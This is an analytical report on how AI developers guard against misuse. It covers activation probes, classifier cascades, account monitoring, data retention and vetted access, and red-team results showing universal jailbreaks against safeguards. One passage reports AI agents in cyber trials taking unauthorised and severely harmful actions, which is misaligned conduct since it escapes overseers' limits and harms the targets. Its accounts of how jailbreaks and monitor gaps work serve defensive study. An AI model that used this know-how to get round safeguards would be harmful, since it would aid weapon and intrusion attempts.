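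The harder problem is that each training example has one label for the entire exchange. Imagine a chemistry lesson that turns into weapon instructions in its last paragraph. The label is "harmful", yet the opening is the same as in many harmless lessons. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, it would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%, and the probe would raise alarms over ordinary chemistry. Anthropic instead weights the penalty at each token by the probe's own score there:

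loss = Σ a_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that equals −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The weights a_t are computed with a softmax, which makes them add up to 1 across the exchange. The number τ, which Anthropic sets to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

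If the smoothed logit is −3 during the innocent lesson and 3 during the weapon instructions, each token of the instructions has about 400 (e^6) times the weight of a token in the lesson. The probe can rate the lesson as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the instructions when they appear. In an exchange that stays harmless, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms, any one of which can end the answer in live use.

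Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe without smoothing, without softmax weighting, and without either. Each technique helped, and using both worked best. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the full probe. That was better than the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and almost as good as the high-compute one. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

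Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

A probe can make sense even for a developer who assumes that the model is steerable, because it depends on the model's own workings but not on the model refusing. A model that an attacker has led into explaining a weapon still has to process the subject, and the probe is used to detect traces of that processing in the activations. Anthropic claims that these traces are much harder to manipulate than the model's final answer. The 7,000 recorded exchanges can't settle this, because nobody adapted those attacks to the probe under test.

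The evidence for combining a probe with a separate classifier is better. Their scores on the recorded attacks agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they detect different signs of danger. Combining the probe with the better classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. It also beat combining the two separate classifiers, which costs more to run. However, the probe had a higher rate of false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

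### The January 2026 system

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45, or 0.65. The classifier's negative score lowers the final score considerably but doesn't cancel out the probe's positive one. Whether the system stops the answer depends on the threshold.

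Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems on compute, robustness and refusals. The table adds 95% intervals to their figures, calculated using the Poisson distribution, a standard method for rare, independent events.

| System | Compute for safeguards, relative to the oldest system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand attempts (95% interval) | Ordinary traffic refused |
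|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 (0.0100–0.0320) | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 (0.0011–0.0320) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 (0.0029–0.0205) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 (0.0001–0.0281) | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the practical system of 2025. At 1%, compute is no longer much of a reason to run a model without classifiers.

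The refusal figures are easier to misread. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but the 2025 figure it compares against is a 0.38-point increase in refusals. That increase was measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table is the refusal rate of a later version of the same design, in its first week on live traffic. Measured against that, the drop is about a third. The final system uses less compute than the two before it but refuses somewhat more often.

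The robustness figures are the least certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is the best result of the four, but a rate based on one event could easily have been several times higher or lower by chance. The rate's uncertainty interval overlaps almost entirely with the oldest system's. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding so few of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the final test.

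The tests also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. These changes were meant to help the attackers, so they may well have made the later systems look weaker than they were. They also make it hard to tell how much of any difference in rates is due to the classifiers.

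A rate per attempt is also a poor guide to an attacker's effort. The red-teamers averaged about one attempt every 32 seconds, based on their estimated hours, and someone with automated tools could work much faster. The attacker who succeeded against the final system took 30 hours and made fewer than 198,000 attempts.

A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks, as it did with the two-stage cascade. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented that cascade as the production-grade system and reported that no attack had drawn fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The later paper repeats the result but adds in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system. The final system may also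 have a universal jailbreak that bounty hunters missed in 1,736 hours of work.

### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI's monitor also runs a fast check before a slow one, but its fast check has an easier task. In the GPT-5 version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe from OpenAI's documentation, the first classifier determines only whether the content is related to biology, without trying to distinguish harmless users from dangerous ones.

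The approach has since grown to cover computer attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models in July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a fast classifier screens every conversation with these models for biological or cyber content. It sends whatever it flags to a safety reasoner, a second model that OpenAI has trained to judge such material.

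A classifier can recognise a topic more easily than an intention. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has to discuss biology in some form, so a topic filter should miss few dangerous conversations unless the attacker can hide the subject altogether. But it also sends every biology student's homework to the second stage, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a harmful exchange, which is harder but leaves less work for the second. A topic filter seems likely to send the most harmless conversations to the second stage when it screens for cyber misuse, because so much ordinary programming resembles it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the two designs but don't test them against each other, so it's unclear from their paper which is more robust.

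The designs have also become more similar. According to NeuralTrust, the two larger GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that read the model's activations during an answer. If these classifiers flag the answer, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. If the check corrects a false alarm, the user gets the answer after a short delay.

NeuralTrust interprets this as a shift in OpenAI's safety case from the model to the systems around it, with refusal training as one layer among several. NeuralTrust sells such systems, so it has an interest in that reading, but OpenAI's later experience gives it some support. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November with a still more capable pair of models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission in the card that it adjusted the models' refusals after "observing regressions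 in jailbreak resistance". A model's own resistance can therefore get worse from one release to the next. A classifier that reads only text can carry over to the new model, but a probe has to be retrained because the new model has different activations.

### Nine attacks among five thousand flags

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate for Anthropic's final system. Suppose also that ten exchanges are malicious and the classifier catches nine; these two numbers are invented and favor the classifier. It would then flag 5,000 exchanges a day, of which 4,991 would be harmless.

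The system then raises 5,000 flags a day, of which nine, or less than 0.2%, are real attacks. The rest are false alarms because harmless exchanges outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. This happens even though the classifier is excellent by most standards, catching 90% of attacks and wrongly flagging only about one harmless exchange in 2,000.

The share of flags that are real depends on how common attacks are, which the developer doesn't control and may not know. With 1,000 malicious exchanges a day and the same accuracy, the classifier would catch 900 and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so roughly 15% of flags would be real. On a test set that is half attacks, the share will be far higher than either of these figures, but the developer can infer little from it about live traffic.

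The response a flag can justify depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Withholding one answer does little harm to an honest user, and doing so 4,991 times a day may be acceptable if it stops nine attempts to build a weapon. Banning every flagged account would be absurd, since almost all the people banned would have done nothing wrong. Having a person read each flagged exchange would find the nine attacks, but it would be expensive. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags would take about 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 50 people.

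The main reason to use a cascade is that a more accurate second stage reduces flags better than a higher threshold does. However, the 0.05% figure is already the flag rate of a cascade, after the second stage has filtered out most of the probe's alarms. The probe alone would have flagged 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 exchanges a day.

An average rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who has 20 exchanges a day would expect three or four false flags a year. In practice, a toxicologist may get them every week, while someone who uses the assistant for recipes and letters will probably never get one. Results in both Anthropic papers suggest this pattern. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions in the 2025 paper, and the probe gave more false alarms on scientific requests in the 2026 paper.

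## What do usage monitoring and access controls add?

A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, but several flags on the same account are much stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, and an honest user has 1,000 exchanges a month. That user has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of getting five or more flags in a month. Now suppose an attacker sends 200 harmful requests, disguised so well that the classifier catches only 5% of them. The attacker still has about a 97% chance of getting at least five flags, so counting flags per account can identify the attacker's account even when the classifier misses most of the requests.

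These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the fact that false flags cluster on specialists such as toxicologists. Even without that clustering, about 170 of every million honest accounts would reach five false flags each month. A developer can therefore use flag counts to choose which accounts to examine, but somebody still has to find out what the account holder is doing.

### What an account's history reveals

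Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of requests that no classifier should flag. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but the same account also contained briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer with the whole account can use the briefings to interpret the other requests, which a classifier can't do if it judges each exchange separately.

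Usage history can also reveal a deception that isn't visible in any single conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic found an app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The studio had used them to exchange messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and it advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, so only the way the studio used the conversations revealed the fraud.

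Reviewers can also connect accounts and websites. Anthropic traced about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms to one operator's account through their shared hosting. Such links also affect how well a ban works. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can ban them together.

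Some evidence of misuse comes later, from outside the company. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa. A reviewer can use such a tip to re-examine old records if they still exist.

### From a flag to a ban

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The classifier blocked every exchange related to the request, and a system with only filters would have stopped there. Anthropic investigated further because the application described the work as civilian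 but placed it at a military research institute.

The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using new accounts under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to other developers' more permissive models.

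The ban therefore barely delayed this operator and shifted some of the risk to other companies' models. The investigation was more useful because it let Anthropic infer from later activity that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal, which it could not have learned from the blocked request.

In less certain cases, a developer can warn the user or suspend the account while a reviewer gathers evidence. Anthropic also demands proof of identity when it finds signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

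The official reason for a ban can be simpler than the concern behind it. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. It banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region. Their location was far easier to establish than their intentions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

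### What had already happened

Threat reports are the main public evidence on how well this monitoring works. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the operation had affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month, including health-care and emergency services, and that ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

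The next major case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic says it detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the most important steps.

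The attackers had divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and had misled the model about their purpose. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak it ran to several operations per second, faster than any person could work. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. But banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network, and by then the group had collected intelligence. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams.

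Counting suspicious techniques might not have singled out the espionage group. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The typical account used Claude for 16 known attack techniques. The espionage group used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts the researchers rated medium risk, and several low-risk accounts used even more. The group was unusual because its software let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and choose the next step itself. A monitor needs the sequence of requests to detect this behaviour.

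The September 2026 report describes a larger operation, against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom were undergraduates. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say when it detected the operation, one part of which ran for at least a month. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

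Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* notes that one AI agent in the case delegated attack tasks to others, and that the operation kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier with access to only one exchange would miss both. Monitoring covers more, but here it didn't catch the operation in time to protect the students or the agency's citizens.

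The speed of attacks is a general problem for monitoring. In another case from the same report, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days would be too late to help that victim, though it could protect later ones. Influence campaigns are slower and give reviewers more time. The operator of the 70 news sites had published at least 8,913 articles before Anthropic removed the account, but most of them drew little response from real readers.

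Anthropic found all of these cases, but nobody knows how many it missed, so the reports can't give a detection rate. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better monitoring, or both. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1% in the second, and they acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which may have excluded attackers who hid their activity well.

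### When there is no record

Many businesses don't want an AI developer to keep their data. A bank may send the model confidential financial information, and a law firm may send privileged documents. Strict rules can limit who may read this material. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer discards each prompt and answer after processing them.

Filters can still work under this arrangement because they act during the exchange. Anthropic has retained its safety classifiers' results for customers with such agreements, and it allows itself to store text when needed to combat misuse. It can therefore still count how often an account is flagged. But if it discards the unflagged exchanges, nobody can later reconstruct a task whose parts all looked harmless.

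The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its requests, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

Anthropic changed its policy in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than those in the cases above. It began keeping all customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even for businesses used to zero retention. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success". Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses.

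In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing with early customers. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI and Anthropic had both concluded that judging one exchange at a time was not enough, but neither wanted to lose customers who refused to hand over their records.

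### Who holds the record under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards?

Anthropic opened its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The system still keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, but in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to Metz, the cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software to scan this storage for 15 minutes at a time. The software looks for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

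When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The customer's own security team then investigates and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Anthropic gets an alert and some metadata but can't read the conversations.

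The customer's own access to the stored records is also limited. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing documentation, that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. A team investigating a flag would presumably have to use the identification numbers to find the conversations in its own logs. A company without good logs might struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

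Moving the human review to the customer makes most sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's credentials, the bank can check whether any of its employees made the requests. It can also judge whether an AI agent that opened an internal database had permission to do so. Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess at both. But the customer has to pay people to go through the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they now have to staff the review queue.

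The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the attacker or makes money from one. A reseller like the chikungunya platform could receive an alert about its own users and dismiss it. Anthropic would know about the alert and could still close the account, but it couldn't read the transcripts to check the reseller's explanation. The system's safety therefore depends partly on controlling which organisations get access, and Anthropic limits the beta to eligible customers.

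Customer-held storage may also make links between accounts harder to find. If an attacker spreads a task across several companies' accounts, each company holds only its own part of the record. Anthropic might connect the parts from metadata, but human reviewers could not compare the conversations as they could with central storage.

The system's coverage also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main programming interface, the Messages API. Exame notes that this coverage doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. While Anthropic was preparing the system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents this as a way to smooth the transition. But for those customers, zero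 retention removed a record that Anthropic had considered necessary when it introduced it in June.

Consumers don't get the same choice. Anthropic's June policy still applies to people who use these models without a business agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic therefore keeps the fullest records on individuals and smaller accounts, while the organisations with the most valuable credentials store their own records.

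### Vetted users and one model with two sets of safeguards

Access controls rely on evidence about the person instead of the text. Developers need them most when the same request can serve a good or bad purpose. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the toxin research through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts working on new compounds. A stricter classifier would have blocked people looking for painkillers. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

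Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program applies this idea to computer security. *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that Claude Opus 4.7 automatically blocks requests that suggest high-risk cyber work. Organisations whose legitimate work might trigger those blocks can apply to join the programme. This helps with false positives, which affect specialists heavily. The developer can keep a low blocking threshold for the public and a higher one for a security firm whose identity and purpose it has checked.

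Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available but blocks sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos allows. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that only selected organisations in the United States can use Mythos. OpenAI similarly divided access when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

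With this arrangement, a developer doesn't have to train a separate, less capable model for the public. But the dangerous capabilities are still in the weights of the public version. If Fable's classifiers fail, an attacker may be able to get help intended only for Mythos users. If the vetting fails, the attacker doesn't need to defeat those classifiers.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also send attackers to another. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of trying to copy Fable's cyber skills by collecting its answers. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, so Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they judged to be less protected. A researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, but classifiers on the stronger models restricted the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4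 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help. Restricting the best model reduces uplift only if the next best model an attacker can reach is much less useful.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

An identity check verifies whoever opens an account, but someone else may use the account later. Businesses usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that their software sends with each request. Anyone who steals the key can make requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. The owner's good reputation also makes the thief's activity less suspicious to the developer.

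Such thefts can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Of 42 targets, at least 14 suffered intrusions, and the activist took records of party donors and members. In a separate case, criminals used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Background checks on the keys' legitimate owners would not have helped, because the owners had done nothing wrong. Monitoring with a record of each account's past use might have, because it could flag a retailer's account that suddenly starts probing other companies' networks.

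Restricted models give thieves another reason to steal keys. One Russian-speaking group took credentials from an AI company and then attacked about thirty more in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model before its release. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. This is good evidence for tightly limiting access, though it concerns only one group. Expanding a trusted programme gives attackers more organisations to steal keys from.

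An insider is harder to exclude because the developer or the employer has given that person access. A scientist at a vetted laboratory can pass every check and then misuse the model, perhaps slowly and in ways that resemble the laboratory's normal work. Someone who knows what the scientist should be doing has the best chance of noticing. This is a reason to have the employer review usage, as under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, unless the employer is involved in the misuse.

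### Who is left out, and who decides?

Rules based on location exclude many people with harmless purposes. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These users had got around its geographic restrictions, so the search can't show how many scientists obeyed the rules and went without access. But it suggests that a scientist's country is a poor indicator of their intentions, even if it matters for what a government might do with the results.

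Limits on access can also exclude people who test the safeguards. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had earlier tested the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, in cyber trials with internet access and without the developer's safeguards. Ticong reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's later simulations suggest that Mythos 5.1 behaves better, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs instead of roughly 80%. An outside tester could have checked that improvement in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before release.

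The developer makes most decisions about access. It chooses which countries to serve, what evidence of identity to accept and which organisations to trust, and it has commercial reasons to favour large customers. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a review by the US government. Access can also change after release, as it did when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026. A British hospital or a Kenyan virologist has little influence over the company or the US government.

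## How long do layered safeguards hold against determined attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the safeguards of leading AI systems for more than two years, often with the developers' cooperation, and has bypassed all of them. The time this takes has risen from minutes to hours for the best-defended systems. Attacks that anyone can find online still work against others.

### AISI's record

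The attackers are specialists whose daily work, according to Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*, is searching for new attacks. His red team has worked with most of the leading developers, and some give it much more than they give ordinary customers. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received early safeguards, classifier data, internal security information and models at several stages of development. An equally skilled outsider without this help might need longer to break the safeguards.

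AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably get forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that AISI found one for every system it had tested. The report also compares attacks on two leading systems, released six months apart, using questions about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

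That comparison measured how often the models complied. AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The times also vary widely between subjects and developers, as these figures from AISI and Davies show.

| What AISI compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
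| One model, on two kinds of request | about 10 minutes (other harmful content) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers, on biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and each figure comes from one team working on particular systems, but the differences are large enough to matter. Developers have built classifiers specifically for biological weapons, where strict filtering has little effect on honest users. AISI also found gaps in protection within single subjects, where a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

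The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In 2025, one model took only about ten minutes to break on subjects other than biology, so the six hours may reflect safeguards OpenAI has since built against cyber misuse.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model could carry out long hacking tasks, and its scores on public tests of offensive skill appeared unaffected. Anthropic had found that the disguises needed to defeat its classifiers made a model much less competent, but that does not seem to have happened here.

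Attackers are improving along with the safeguards. Davies says his team has answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As computers do more of the search for jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a less complete measure of the resources an attack requires.

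### Do more capable models resist better?

When Davies began this work, some people expected that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests reliably. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared the average attack success rate on each model with that model's score on the GPQA science questions.

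The more capable models resisted slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Even this effect may not come from capability, because developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them. Davies attributes the large gains, such as the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours, to targeted investment in classifiers and training.

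The evidence is not conclusive, since it comes from one competition and one benchmark, which Davies himself calls flawed. But the result gives developers little reason to expect the next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is smarter.

### Three layers and a thousand attempts

Defence in depth is very strong in theory. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, independently of one another, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

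A determined adversary doesn't stop at one attempt, though. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If the developer bans the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

In this example, the ban lowers an attacker's chance of success more than a fourth safeguard of the same quality would. A fourth safeguard would cut the pass rate to one in 10,000, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would still have a nearly 10% chance of getting through at least once.

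However, the 1% applies to each account, so bans protect the system only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker with 100 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. With 5,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic banned at once in the Alibaba case, the attacker could expect around 50 successes.

This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, so it overestimates the success of attackers who merely repeat themselves. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how often a model answered plainly worded harmful questions when given different numbers of tries. With five tries per question, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% of the questions at least once. With 80 tries, that rose to 9%, compared with the roughly 56% expected if every try had the same independent chance of success.

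Repetition worked far better against Vicuna, an older open-weight model, where the share rose from 58% with five tries to 98% with 80. Against a well-trained model, an attacker has to change the request, and the change can matter much more than the number of tries. The strongest of the 19 attacks Luo and Han tested got Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 60% of the questions with only 36 tries per question.

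### When the layers share a weakness

The one-in-1,000 figure also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If each still stops 90% of attempts, but 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three share, at least one attempt in 50 succeeds. An attacker who can make ten attempts before a ban then has an almost one in five chance of success, instead of 1%. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still stop 90% of attempts.

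The layers are likely to share weaknesses because developers often build the classifiers from the same family as the model they protect, and language models write many of the training examples. If those examples omit an unusual kind of request, the underlying model and both classifiers may all miss it.

Attacks also carry over from one model to another, which suggests that separately trained models share weaknesses. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on leading commercial systems. Luo and Han tested five attacks of this general kind, developed with the help of one model and then tried on others. The best attack got Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 5% for plain requests with the same number of tries. The same attack got GPT-4o to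 answer only 9%, compared with 7% for plain requests, so an attacker can't count on any particular weakness being shared.

These results compare whole models, and the overlap between the layers of a single system could be larger or smaller. A developer can reduce that overlap by making the layers examine different things. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend separate checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and the answer, using both text and internal activations. Anthropic's tests support this advice, since its probe and text classifier together caught more attacks than two text classifiers did.

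Adding a layer can make a system less safe. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six small open-weight models with a fixed list of 250 unsafe questions. One defence, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, was the most effective of the 11 on a DeepSeek model, cutting the share of unsafe questions answered from 18.1% to 7.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised that share from 7.5% to 25.6%. A separate classifier that can only block text is safer in this respect because it doesn't change what the model reads.

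Correlation matters most when the attacker adapts. In the example above, someone who sends attempts at random will hit a shared weakness only 2% of the time, but an adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to search for it. Once they find it, the average success rate hardly matters, because a universal jailbreak will keep working until the developer repairs the system. OpenAI acknowledges that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", in a statement thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, and then lists layers including account signals, access limits and continued testing.

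### Prepared attacks and adaptive attackers

Most published comparisons of safeguards use attacks that researchers prepare in advance. Timm and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI ran such a test on four leading models in July 2026. They built 67 components from public sources and their own work, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

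Of the 1,000 attacks from the random search, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 attacks were universal for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, but more effectively. Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

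FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that if a universal jailbreak exists for either of these two models, finding it with the same toolkit would cost more than $14,000. This estimate is less reassuring given AISI's results for GPT-5.6, where experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. At $500 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 28 hours of an expert's work.

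Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which probably explains much of the difference. But OpenAI had also fixed the specific weaknesses that AISI reported before launch, so the safeguards may have been stronger in the July test. AISI may also have had better access.

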